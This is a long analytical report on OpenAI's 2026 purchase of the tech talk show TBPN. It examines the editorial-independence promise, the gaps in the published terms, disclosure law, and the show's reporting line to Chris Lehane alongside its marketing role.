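# TBPN's editorial independence under OpenAI and Chris Lehane

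## TBPN, its hosts and its sale to OpenAI

Technology Business Programming Network, or TBPN, is a live online talk show about technology and business. Two former start-up founders, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, host it from Los Angeles for three hours every weekday. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had bought the show. TBPN covered OpenAI and its competitors before the sale and still does. OpenAI promised that the team would keep making its own editorial decisions. The effect of that promise depends partly on what sort of show TBPN already was.

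### The show and its audience

TBPN began in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called *Technology Brothers*. The show's president, Dylan Abruscato, told Frankel (2026), in *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN*, that the hosts recorded the early episodes in a dark room at the Jonathan Club in downtown Los Angeles. They renamed the show TBPN in March 2025 and began streaming live every weekday.

The hosts have taken their material from X, the social network, since the show began. At first they printed out other people's posts and read them aloud, expecting the people who wrote them to share the moment and bring in more viewers. This mostly worked. *What's behind the TBPN tech biz talk show* (Roush, 2026) reprints a Fast Company account of the method. The set is more polished now, but the hosts still read posts aloud. In a May 2026 broadcast, they read out a newspaper report on the rocket company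 SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public, then a string of posts about it, joking and speculating as they went.

Guests take up the rest of the time. Coogan and Hays (2026) published a running order for an edition of *TBPN* in early October 2026, with about fifty minutes of news and chat followed by seven guests in about an hour and a half. The guests included a think-tank fellow, the chief executive of the nutrition company AG1, several people from young companies and a product manager for ChatGPT. CTV News noted that the hosts bang a gong when guests announce that they have raised money.

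The show's interviews are rarely adversarial. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, described them as friendly and called techno-optimism the show's defining trait. Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded the website Gawker, told NPR that the hosts generally think most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, called the interviews "schmoozy". All of them were describing the show as it was when OpenAI bought it, so its friendliness predates OpenAI's ownership.

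TBPN's audience is small by broadcasting standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026) reported a staff of 11 and the usual audience figure, 70,000 viewers an episode across all platforms. A few weeks before the sale, The Ankler's *The Live Show Silicon Valley Can’t Quit* put the average at about 50,000 unique live viewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* found much lower view counts on YouTube alone, from the low thousands into five digits. These figures count different things, so they may not conflict, but they suggest that most viewing happens outside YouTube. At the time of the sale, the show had around 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers, according to Michigan Public.

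The show is worth owning because founders, investors and executives watch it, and some of them come on it to make announcements. In March 2026 Travis Kalanick, who used to run Uber, drove to the studio to reveal a new name and new lines of business for his current company. The Ankler reported that he complained within minutes about his Uber days, when he had to make decisions around what the New York Times was going to write. Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and CNBC then picked up the interview. A remark on TBPN can therefore reach well beyond the live audience, and executives find the setting comfortable. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, have all been guests.

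### The hosts and Sam Altman

Neither host came from journalism. Coogan co-founded Soylent, which sells meal-replacement drinks, and Lucy, a nicotine pouch brand. He also built a YouTube channel of short documentaries to nearly half a million subscribers. Hays started a YouTube advertising network in college and later founded Party Round, a tool that helped start-ups raise money. They interview founders as former founders, which is a large part of the show's appeal to its guests. Because their background is in building and promoting companies, they also came to the show without newsroom habits such as keeping a distance from the people they cover.

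Coogan knew Altman long before the show began. "He funded my first company in 2013," Coogan wrote on the day of the sale, in a post that CTV News quoted. On the air that day, he told viewers about the investment and said that he and Altman had known each other for about 13 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. The two also overlapped through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman once ran. Coogan later worked at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, where he says the first deal he came across was OpenAI's funding round of late 2022.

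Altman had appeared on the show several times, most recently in February 2026, and calls it his favourite tech show. He wrote after the sale that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and that he would probably help by making "occasional stupid decisions". He may well mean it, but Coogan would have had personal reasons to be gentle with him even if OpenAI had not bought the show, and any attempt to measure the effect of the sale has to allow for that.

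### The sale

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the purchase in a message to staff, which OpenAI (2026) published the same day. TBPN would join OpenAI's Strategy organization and report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that Simo had led the deal and that some employees took the news for a late April Fools' joke. The purchase was unusual for OpenAI, which had mostly bought companies in and around AI to recruit their people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026).

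Neither side disclosed the price. Most outlets repeated a figure of "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) attributed to one unnamed source who spoke to the Financial Times. Two months later, Frankel gave a reported range of $100 million to $125 million without naming the source. OpenAI's June 2026 filing to go public might have revealed the price, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the filing was confidential.

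Even the lowest of these figures, $100 million, would be twenty times the roughly $5 million that TBPN took in advertising in 2025. The price looks more ordinary against forecasts for 2026, though these differ. The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of more than $30 million at the time of the sale, while Axios cited a target of $15 million. The forecasts may not matter much, because OpenAI reportedly meant to wind the advertising business down, so it presumably bought TBPN for something other than revenue. OpenAI could also easily afford the purchase. It had just raised $122 billion, and $300 million would be about a quarter of one per cent of that.

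Simo gave two reasons for buying TBPN in her message. First, she wrote that the standard communications playbook "just doesn't apply to us", because OpenAI was driving a large technological shift and had a responsibility to help create a space for "a real, constructive conversation" about it. TBPN had already built such a space, so buying it made more sense to her than starting afresh. Second, she wanted to use the team's marketing skills outside the show. In the same announcement, Hays spoke of wanting to move from commentary to "real impact" on how people around the world receive and understand AI.

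Outside observers mostly said the same thing more bluntly. In *With an IPO on the horizon, OpenAI needs to own the narrative*, Oreskovic (2026) argued that a company hoping to sell shares to the public needed a better story quickly, and that the quickest way to control a story is to own the medium. In *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, Shontell (2026) thought OpenAI might have wanted the hosts as much as the show, because it had been without a chief communications officer since earlier in the year. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among tech insiders. She added that the plan could backfire, because an audience that comes to see the show as a company mouthpiece may stop taking it seriously. That would give OpenAI a selfish reason to leave the hosts alone,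 at least where viewers would notice.

OpenAI's public image was poor at the time. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that most American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and Oreskovic thought the episode left OpenAI "looking like the bad guy". Altman said he had misjudged how much people distrusted the technology. Investors also seemed less keen on OpenAI. Bloomberg reported weaker demand for its privately traded shares.

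In March, shortly before the purchase, Simo had warned OpenAI's staff off "side quests", meaning projects that distracted from the company's priorities. OpenAI then closed Sora, its video-generation app, and put plans for erotic content in ChatGPT on hold. Simo also led the purchase of TBPN, which suggests that the company's leaders had come to see public opinion as a priority in its own right. If their only priority were building AI models and selling them to companies, a talk show would look like a side quest. OpenAI therefore has a strong and current interest in what the programme's audience thinks, though none of this shows that anyone at the company intended to interfere with the programme.

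### How an owner can matter without giving orders

Editorial independence is the power of a programme's makers to decide what to cover, whom to invite and what to say without needing the owner's approval or being punished for their choices. A live show is hard to approve in advance, a point Coogan made on the day of the sale when he said that the hosts did not need to run anything past anyone. But an owner can still punish the makers afterwards by cutting a budget or passing someone over for promotion.

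A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's duty to the audience and their own or their employer's interest pull in different directions. A host can have a conflict and still treat a story fairly. TBPN had conflicts before April 2026. Its sponsors included Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT, and Coogan had a history with Altman. OpenAI's ownership is a much larger conflict, because a show with a dozen sponsors can risk annoying one of them more easily than it can risk annoying its only owner.

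The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the audience when the show's owner has a stake in a subject so that viewers can discount what they hear. Disclosure takes little effort, but it helps only with what airs, because hosts can't attach it to an interview that never took place.

Self-censorship means leaving out or softening material without being told to, because of what the owner might think or do. Suppose a TBPN producer has one free slot and two people who want it, an engineer who has just left OpenAI and thinks the company rushed a product, and a founder with a new funding round. Nobody at OpenAI knows about either of them, but the producer knows who approves next year's budget, imagines the awkward week the engineer might cause, and books the founder. Viewers get a good interview, and the producer may sincerely believe that the founder was the better guest. OpenAI has given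 no order, so there is no email for anyone to leak.

Other companies can also change the coverage by refusing to appear. TBPN depends on executives giving it interviews and early news, and on the day of the sale Axios doubted whether OpenAI's competitors would keep coming. If they stop, the show will tilt towards OpenAI even if its hosts are fair. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that people worried about slanted coverage are missing the larger change, which is that OpenAI is now closer to where opinions first form. That is probably true of the industry insiders who watch TBPN, but it is harder to believe of the general public, most of whom have never heard of the show.

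A soft interview with an OpenAI executive is weak evidence that ownership has made TBPN's coverage unfair, because the show's interviews were usually soft before OpenAI bought it. A difference in how the show treats OpenAI and its rivals would be better evidence. If the hosts dwell on Anthropic's bad weeks and hurry through OpenAI's, or if they stop inviting critics of OpenAI whom they would once have had on, ownership becomes a likelier explanation than the hosts' temperament. The opposite pattern would count in the hosts' favour. If a rival's chief executive stops appearing, the reason is harder to judge, because the hosts may have stopped asking or the rival may have started declining.

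## What OpenAI promised in writing, and what the published terms leave out

OpenAI's published promise to TBPN is three sentences in a message to staff from Fidji Simo, which the company released on the day of the sale. Simo called editorial independence a core part of the purchase and wrote that TBPN would continue to run its programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. She added that this freedom was foundational to the show's credibility and that OpenAI was "explicitly protecting" it "as part of this agreement". Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can judge the promise only from those sentences and from what executives have said since.

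### Simo's memo, clause by clause

If TBPN runs its own programming, OpenAI can't order a segment on a new model, move an interview to suit a product launch or drop a regular feature it dislikes. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products, Buys Tech-Industry Talk* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the show also controls its production schedule. *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast*, a CNN report by Gold and Stelter, cites a post on X in which TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, added the show's branding. These controls all concern how the show runs while it exists. Simo wrote that OpenAI would support the show and help it grow, but she didn't say with how much money or for how long.

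Under the clause on guests, OpenAI can't veto a guest or order the hosts to take one. It can still suggest people, as any company's publicists do, although a suggestion from the owner is harder to turn down than one from a stranger. OpenAI also still decides which of its own staff appear. If the hosts gave Sam Altman a tough interview and OpenAI's executives then stayed away for three months, OpenAI would still be complying with the clause, because the hosts would still be choosing their guests.

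The third clause, on editorial decisions, is the broadest. On a plain reading, it covers which stories the hosts pick, what they say about them and how sharply they say it. OpenAI could not ask to approve a script or tell the hosts to drop a story. It could still complain afterwards, because a complaint does not change the decision.

It is less clear whether the clause lets the hosts report what they learn inside OpenAI. Coogan and Hays now work for the company, and employees normally owe their employer confidentiality. If Hays heard in a meeting that a product was running late, telling viewers might count as an editorial decision or as a leak, and Simo's wording doesn't settle which. Most companies would call it a leak. The hosts may therefore be less free to talk about OpenAI than they were before the sale, even though they know more about it.

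Simo promised the hosts freedom rather than giving them a duty to the audience, so they may be as kind to OpenAI as they like. Martin Peers of The Information, whom Gold and Stelter quote, called the promise "irrelevant" for roughly this reason. He could not imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI and asked what the independence was for. Peers is right that such a promise is worth less to a show that seldom wanted to use it, but it still matters. The hosts decide every day which of two AI stories to lead with and how long to spend on a rival's good news, and an owner could influence those decisions even if nobody at the show ever proposed investigating OpenAI.

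The memo's first audience was OpenAI's own employees. It said that TBPN chooses its own guests, which probably helps if a communications manager is tempted to call a producer about the next day's guest. But Simo did not tell employees to keep their distance from the show, or tell the hosts whom to contact if someone didn't.

### The agreement and the "Covenant"

There is decent evidence that the promise is in the contract as well as the memo. Kirkland & Ellis, OpenAI's law firm on the deal, repeated it in *Kirkland Advises OpenAI on Acquisition of TBPN* (2026), listing the show's three freedoms after the words "as part of the agreement". Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive to whom the show reports, told Gold and Stelter that the contract includes guarantees of editorial independence. He also described an "editorial independence commitment that's built into the agreement" in Semafor's *OpenAI’s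 talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

These accounts all come from the buyer's side. Still, OpenAI would gain little by inventing a clause in a contract that the other side also signed, and Abruscato's post fits what Lehane said. The clause very likely exists, but its wording is unknown. Lehane's "guarantees" and "commitment" could describe anything from a detailed set of prohibitions to a single sentence much like Simo's.

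The clause is reportedly called the "Editorial Independence Covenant", but the name is hard to trace. Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, quoted the phrase on the day of the sale in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN* (Malik, 2026) without saying where he had found it, and he took the need for a new phrase as a bad sign. Simo's memo does not contain it. Malik also complained of a press release that mentioned editorial independence four times, whereas Simo used those words once, so Malik may have been reading another document.

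The word "covenant" may come from The Prompt, OpenAI's newsletter, which discussed the purchase. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Surprise Move* compares the show with ABC, MSNBC and Bloomberg News but doesn't use the word. The word is also missing from the Journal's list of what the show controls, as Daring Fireball quotes it, and from Coogan's remarks that Axios reported. So far, the only evidence for the name is that Malik put it in quotation marks.

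The word "covenant" may not matter much. Lawyers use it for any promise in a contract to do or not do something, and agreements to buy companies contain many such promises. Malik is probably wrong to hear something sinister in the word, but it isn't reassuring either, because a covenant can be strong or weak depending on its wording.

### A checklist of safeguards

If someone at OpenAI pressed the hosts to drop a guest and they refused, the memo would support their decision, but the outcome would depend on who can dismiss them, who pays for the show and who settles the dispute. The table shows what is publicly known about each of these questions. "Stated" means OpenAI or its lawyers have published the answer, and "reported" means it comes from a journalist or a remark by one of the parties.

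| Question | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides programming, guests and editorial matters? | Stated | TBPN, in Simo's memo |
| Is the promise part of the contract? | Stated | Yes, according to Simo and Kirkland & Ellis |
| Who controls the production schedule and branding? | Reported | TBPN, according to the Journal and Abruscato |
| Who can dismiss the hosts? | Unknown | Nothing published |
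| Who sets the budget? | Unknown | Lehane told Semafor that OpenAI would help provide resources |
| How long does the promise last? | Unknown | No minimum term or end date published |
| Who judges a breach? | Unknown | Nothing published |
| What is the remedy for a breach? | Unknown | Nothing published |
| Must the hosts disclose OpenAI's ownership on air? | Unknown | Nothing published |
| Does the promise expressly cover stories about OpenAI? | Unknown | Simo's general wording would include them, but she did not single them out |

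The contract may cover every point marked "unknown" in the table, and the companies had ordinary commercial reasons to keep it private. But OpenAI could publish the independence clause without revealing the price, which would be an easy way to answer its critics.

The terms on dismissal probably matter most. A contract can limit an owner to dismissing a host for serious misconduct and specify that nothing said on air counts as misconduct. Without such a term, OpenAI could replace the hosts over their choice of guest. Coogan and Hays have some protection regardless of the contract, because they are most of what OpenAI bought. Firing them would destroy most of the value of a purchase that reportedly cost at least $100 million, and it would be front-page news in the industry where OpenAI most wants the show to be liked. A producer who books guests has no such protection, and OpenAI could move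 or replace one without many viewers noticing.

The published terms also leave out the hosts' pay. Kirkland & Ellis listed four executive compensation lawyers on its team for the deal. That is normal when a buyer wants founders to stay, and buyers often hold back part of the price or grant shares that the founders earn over several years. If OpenAI did either here, each host may have a lot of money that depends on staying in good standing, and it would matter a great deal whether a dispute over coverage could cost them any of it. Nobody outside the deal knows whether the hosts have such an arrangement.

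OpenAI reportedly planned to close TBPN's advertising business, which would leave OpenAI as the only known source of money for the studio, the staff and any expansion. TBPN made a profit before the sale, but it now depends on what OpenAI decides to spend, and OpenAI could find a respectable reason to spend less. A budget guaranteed for a fixed number of years would help, but the published terms don't show whether the contract includes one.

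A breach would be hard to prove and perhaps harder to remedy. Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a viewer who suspected interference would have no claim. TBPN is very unlikely to sue OpenAI, which now owns it. Coogan and Hays could sue if the promise was made to them personally, but they would be suing their employer over a lost interview, and courts usually award compensation for financial loss, which in this case might be close to nothing. A useful clause would therefore specify a remedy in advance, such as a fixed payment or a right to buy the show back. It would also appoint an outside body to decide whether the promise had been broken, like the committee that News Corp accepted when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal.

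The hosts and OpenAI could also weaken the promise themselves, because the parties to a private contract can change it whenever they both agree. If they decided next year that the clause was getting in the way of a joint project, they could quickly relax it, and neither would have to tell the audience.

### What Altman, Lehane and the hosts have said

Executives have offered assurances about some of what the published terms leave out. In an interview with Mike Allen of Axios on the day of the sale, Altman said the hosts would "completely maintain their independence", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence*. He acknowledged that other technology companies had supported media outlets without managing to convey such independence. He said his only worry was whether the world "still trusts" the hosts to be "harsh on us" and fair to the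 rest of the industry.

Altman's remark has some practical value, because if a vice-president complains about a segment, the hosts can answer that the chief executive publicly said he wanted harshness. But the worry he described is about trust, and hosts can be harsh without being trustworthy. Viewers would soon lose faith in hosts who praised every OpenAI product, but would find it much harder to notice if the hosts were harsh about small things, such as a clumsy product name, and quiet about large ones. The word "still" also overstates how harsh the show was before OpenAI owned it, given how friendly its interviews were.

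Lehane argued that the show's independence would serve OpenAI's own interest. He told Semafor that the more independent the show was, and the more people recognised it as independent, "the more effective it's going to be". He cited the resurgence of Elon Musk's X to show what corporate ownership can do to a media outlet, and presented TBPN as an alternative. Jessica Lessin, founder of The Information, also compared TBPN to X, but to make the opposite point. Gold and Stelter quote her as saying that Musk "has X" and now Altman "has TBPN".

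Lehane's argument from self-interest is easier to believe than one from principle, and it is usually a good one. It is weaker if a damaging story breaks just before OpenAI sells shares to the public, when the company might care more about the next few days than about the show's reputation in two years. Lehane also told CNN that the deal resembled sponsored content in news outlets and the channels that sports teams run for themselves. These are odd examples for someone defending independence, because advertisers pay for sponsored content that suits them, and nobody expects a football club's own channel to call for the manager to be fired.

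The hosts' statements vary. Hays did not mention editorial independence in the comment that OpenAI published beneath Simo's memo. He wrote that TBPN had been critical of the industry at times and that, once he got to know Altman and his team, their "openness to feedback" stood out most. Colleagues and consultants give feedback, usually in private, though it would be unfair to read much into one word of a press statement. Hays was describing how he saw OpenAI and made no promise about how he would cover it.

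Coogan addressed coverage more directly on air. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), an unofficial summary of that day's broadcast, he called the American AI industry "the most important thing" and said he cared more about its strength and variety than about OpenAI's success alone. He compared this with his time at Founders Fund, where he had never treated another investor's win as his own firm's loss. That should reassure Anthropic and Google, which are American companies. It is less reassuring for viewers who want to know whether the whole industry is making a mistake, because a host who puts the industry first has a reason to criticize all of it less.

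According to the same summary, the hosts said they had turned down exclusivity deals in the past and sent scoops elsewhere, preferring to use the show for context and discussion. If they keep to that, TBPN is unlikely to break a damaging story about OpenAI, as was the case before the sale. Its independence will show mainly in whether the hosts cover such a story after a newspaper publishes it, how long they spend on it and whom they invite to discuss it.

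Altman invested in Coogan's first company and, according to the summary, also helped it through a financing crisis. A contract can forbid OpenAI to give Coogan orders, but it can't prevent any gratitude he feels toward Altman from influencing his coverage.

### The argument from live broadcasting

Coogan also assured viewers that "we can say whatever we want because we're live," according to Axios. In the same remarks, he said that "a core part of this is editorial independence." This repeats Simo's memo word for word, so he was probably reading it aloud. The point about being live seems to be his own.

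No lawyer or publicist could clear in advance everything Coogan and Hays say, because they talk for much of three hours, often in response to other people's posts. To block remarks before they aired, OpenAI would need a broadcast delay and someone to cut the remarks, and regular viewers would notice the first time that happened.

Much of the programme is decided before the hosts go on air, though. Somebody has to invite the guests and draw up a running order, and anyone at OpenAI who saw it the night before could raise a concern. TBPN also publishes clips and a newsletter, which aren't live, so an editor can leave things out of them. The guest list is much more exposed to prior approval than the hosts' conversation, which is the safest part of the show.

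Broadcasting live also doesn't protect the hosts from consequences after the show. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff. Suppose Hays says on air that OpenAI's new coding model is worse than Anthropic's. Nobody can stop him, because the show is live. Later he asks for two more producers, and OpenAI refuses for reasons that may be perfectly good. Hays can't tell whether his comment affected the decision, and he may soften his criticism next time.

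The Decoder went further and called OpenAI's promises contradictory, arguing that an outlet that answers to a company's communications department can't be independent, however much freedom it starts with. That seems too strong, because a contract can let an owner manage a show while forbidding the owner to punish it for what it broadcasts. The published terms don't show whether this contract does so. The Decoder's point does hold against Coogan's argument about being live, however. He could have said the same thing on 1 April, before OpenAI had announced anything, because the show was already live. To add anything, the contract would have to protect the show after it airs.

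### Whether the law requires disclosure

No published term requires the hosts to remind viewers who owns the show, but US consumer law may sometimes require it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, publishes guides on endorsements. In its advice to the public, the FTC gives the example of someone who raves about a product while working for the company that sells it, and says a buyer would want to know about the connection. Coogan and Hays are in much the same position when they praise ChatGPT.

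The underlying law bans deception. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026), writing before the sale, explained that a practice can be deceptive if it omits something that matters and the omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Anyone paid to endorse a product must disclose the payment clearly and conspicuously if consumers would otherwise give the endorsement more weight.

Whether an endorser must disclose a payment depends largely on what the audience already expects. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a film star who endorses a food in a television commercial need not disclose the fee, even if it is $1 million, because viewers ordinarily expect such payments. TBPN's regular viewers almost certainly know about the sale, so the hosts might argue that they need not disclose their tie to OpenAI either. That argument is much weaker for someone who comes across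 a forty-second clip on X and takes the hosts for ordinary commentators. If the hosts recommend an OpenAI product in that clip, the safe course is to mention their employer there.

These rules concern endorsements, which are a small part of what TBPN broadcasts. A host who tells viewers to try ChatGPT for their tax return is plainly endorsing it. It is much harder to call a gentle interview with Altman about regulation an endorsement, or a long, gleeful segment on a rival's failed launch. The rules also do not require the hosts to cover a story about OpenAI that they would rather skip.

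## Reporting to Chris Lehane and working on OpenAI's marketing

The sale agreement limits what OpenAI may do about TBPN's coverage, but OpenAI still manages the people who produce it, through Chris Lehane, who became known for political damage control. TBPN's staff also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and the company planned to close the advertising business that used to pay for the show. These arrangements could affect the coverage without anyone breaking the agreement.

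### Lehane's career

Lehane worked in the Clinton White House in the 1990s and helped defend the president during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. Lapowsky's profile *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, which draws on interviews with 18 people, credits him with coining the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" for the Clintons' enemies. In 2012 he co-wrote *Masters of Disaster*, a book of ten commandments for damage control, the seventh of which is "Respond with Overwhelming Force".

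Lehane led policy and communications at Airbnb, the home-rental company, from 2015 to 2021, according to Fox News' short biography, *Chris Lehane*. He helped Airbnb fight off local housing rules, then joined the investment firm Haun Ventures and began advocating for the cryptocurrency industry. He set up Fairshake, a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fairshake helped defeat candidates hostile to crypto in 2024. Lehane also sits on the board of Coinbase, a crypto company that was one of Fairshake's main contributors.

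Lehane was a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he helped Altman through the crisis. He joined the company early in 2024 and was its vice-president of global policy by that August, as Tanna (2024) noted in *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*.

OpenAI describes Lehane's job as policy work in the public interest. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky that he aimed to make AI's disruption work "to people's benefit and not at their expense" by being clear about what the company sees and by bringing solutions. She also credited him with pushing OpenAI to hire Aaron Chatterji, who had worked in the Biden administration, as its chief economist. A friend of Lehane's said that he has to believe in a fight before he will join it.

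### OpenAI's political work

Much of that fighting is over state law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, though the company says it took that position before Lehane ran policy. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote another safety bill, the RAISE Act, to resemble a California law before signing it in December 2025, and Lehane publicly praised her for it. He calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that work as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported in September that his team had hired three more people to work on state policy.

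It is often unclear how much Lehane has to do with OpenAI's rougher tactics. When non-profit groups opposed the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, OpenAI subpoenaed several of them. A sheriff's deputy took one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, and Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI said its lawyers, not Lehane, were in charge of such matters, but his critics see his style in the subpoenas. An interviewer at Amherst College once suggested to Lehane that his method was to fight back and "make it hurt". He agreed, but that doesn't show he was involved in the subpoenas.

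Lehane's link to the super PAC Leading the Future is better documented. The PAC launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, to oppose a patchwork of state AI laws and the politicians who promote them. Lapowsky reported that Lehane helped create it and that its founders modelled it on Fairshake. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The PAC's adverts accused Bores of "powering" deportations because he used to work for Palantir, a data company with a contract from the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he left over that contract, and one of Palantir's co-founders is a donor to the PAC.

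People disagree about how responsible OpenAI is for any of this. The company referred Lapowsky's questions to the PAC, which did not reply, but The Information reported that Lehane gives the PAC "informal advice". Politics has also caused arguments inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed for employees a post about AI policy and the company's political activity. The title suggests that employees can sometimes make the company's leaders back down, which is a small point in TBPN's favour.

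On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Politico published a memo by Lehane called "2028: The AI Election". He predicts that AI will be the main issue in the next presidential race and asks candidates five questions, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. He also warns that supporting a moratorium on data centres could turn out like voting for the Iraq war in 2002. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* that OpenAI would also like people to call data centres "compute campuses". If TBPN's hosts start using the phrase, they probably got it from OpenAI.

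The polling in Lehane's memo gives a different impression depending on which figure comes first. He reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favour a pause. But the 66% includes 53% who want stronger safeguards, so only 13% support development without asking for them, fewer than favour a pause. Lehane's job gives him every reason to lead with the 66%, but a talk-show host reading out the same poll might just as reasonably begin with the 13%.

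### Who TBPN answers to now

TBPN very probably still reports to Lehane. Simo put it under him in an April memo, and OpenAI has not announced that it has moved. But the management around him has changed a good deal, starting the day after the sale.

On 3 April OpenAI told staff that Simo, who had led the purchase and written the promise, was going on medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman would run the product organization in her absence and that three other executives would share the business side. In July Simo announced that her recovery would take longer than expected and that she would stay only as a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, 2026). Brockman, Kwon and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, were to divide her duties, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited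 in InternetUA's *Друга генеральна директорка OpenAI йде з компанії* (2026).

The promise is very likely in the contract, in which case it binds OpenAI regardless of who works there. But Simo was the executive best placed to say what it meant. If the hosts have a complaint, they can still ask her what she intended, but she no longer runs anything at OpenAI.

Lehane most likely reports to Kwon. Simo placed TBPN in the Strategy organization, and Axios described that organization as Kwon's when it reported that OpenAI's work with governments would move there. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published an org chart, and a chief global affairs officer may in practice deal directly with Altman.

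Lehane also ran OpenAI's communications team for most of 2026. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he filled in after the previous head, Hannah Wong, left in January, while the company looked for a replacement. He was therefore also in charge of dealing with the press when TBPN joined OpenAI and began reporting to him. This makes The Decoder's complaint about a show answering to a communications department fairer than Lehane's title suggests.

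Hazelbaker takes over communications in early December and reports to Brockman. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026) lists her responsibilities as communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships. A talk show with a large following on X would fit several of those, so OpenAI may move TBPN to her. The show would still be connected to politics through Brockman, who helped to fund Leading the Future.

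### Promoting OpenAI and covering it

Simo wanted TBPN's team for more than the show. The memo OpenAI published praised their "comms and marketing instincts". TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would rely on TBPN's staff for communications and marketing. OpenAI needed the help because it had no permanent head of communications and its chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, was stepping down to recover from cancer.

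OpenAI has not said how much time the team spends on this work or which campaigns it has helped with. TBPN has a small staff and three hours to fill every day, so the same people probably work on both the show and the marketing.

Suppose OpenAI asks Coogan in March how to present a new coding assistant, and he suggests a name, a launch video and a line about why it beats Anthropic's. The product comes out in April and programmers dislike it. Coogan now has to discuss on air a product he helped market, and fair coverage would mean telling viewers that his own pitch was wrong. He might manage it, but most people would find it hard, even if nobody at OpenAI asked them for favorable coverage.

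News organizations usually handle this conflict of interest by separating sales staff from reporters. OpenAI could do the same by giving the marketing work to staff who never appear on air or choose guests. It has not said that it does, and Simo's memo suggests otherwise. She described the marketing work and, two sentences later, welcomed Hays, Coogan and Abruscato by name.

Disclosure would help, and it takes only a few seconds. Viewers learn more from a host who says "I worked on this launch" than from one who reminds them that OpenAI owns the show. But a host can't disclose work on a product that is still secret. If Hays knows that OpenAI will release a cheaper model next week, he may be less impressed by a rival's price cut today, and he can't tell viewers why.

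TBPN promoted companies before OpenAI bought it. Hays told Net Influencer that he wanted every advertiser to be "effectively in every piece of content we put out". PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* (2026) contrasted media that stay independent of the companies they cover with media that sell to them. TBPN was already in the second group, but its customers at the time competed with one another.

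### From 25 advertisers to one owner

Before the sale, TBPN had no outside investors. Advertisers paid for the show, and the hosts decided how to spend the money.

The conflicting forecasts of TBPN's advertising revenue for 2026 probably date from different times. Net Influencer gave the $15 million figure during 2025, as a goal. Abruscato had joined to help meet it by tripling the $5 million expected that year. After the sale, Fortune (2026) gave a target of around $30 million, which roughly matches the Journal's figure. Most likely, sales went better than planned and TBPN raised its target, while Axios repeated the older one. Since OpenAI planned to wind down the advertising, nobody is likely to find out how close TBPN would have come to its target.

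The show had more than 25 advertisers, including Google's Gemini, so the average advertiser accounted for less than 4% of its advertising revenue. Payments surely varied, and losing a big sponsor would have hurt more than losing an average one, but TBPN could have carried on without any single advertiser. Now it would have to start selling advertising again to carry on without OpenAI.

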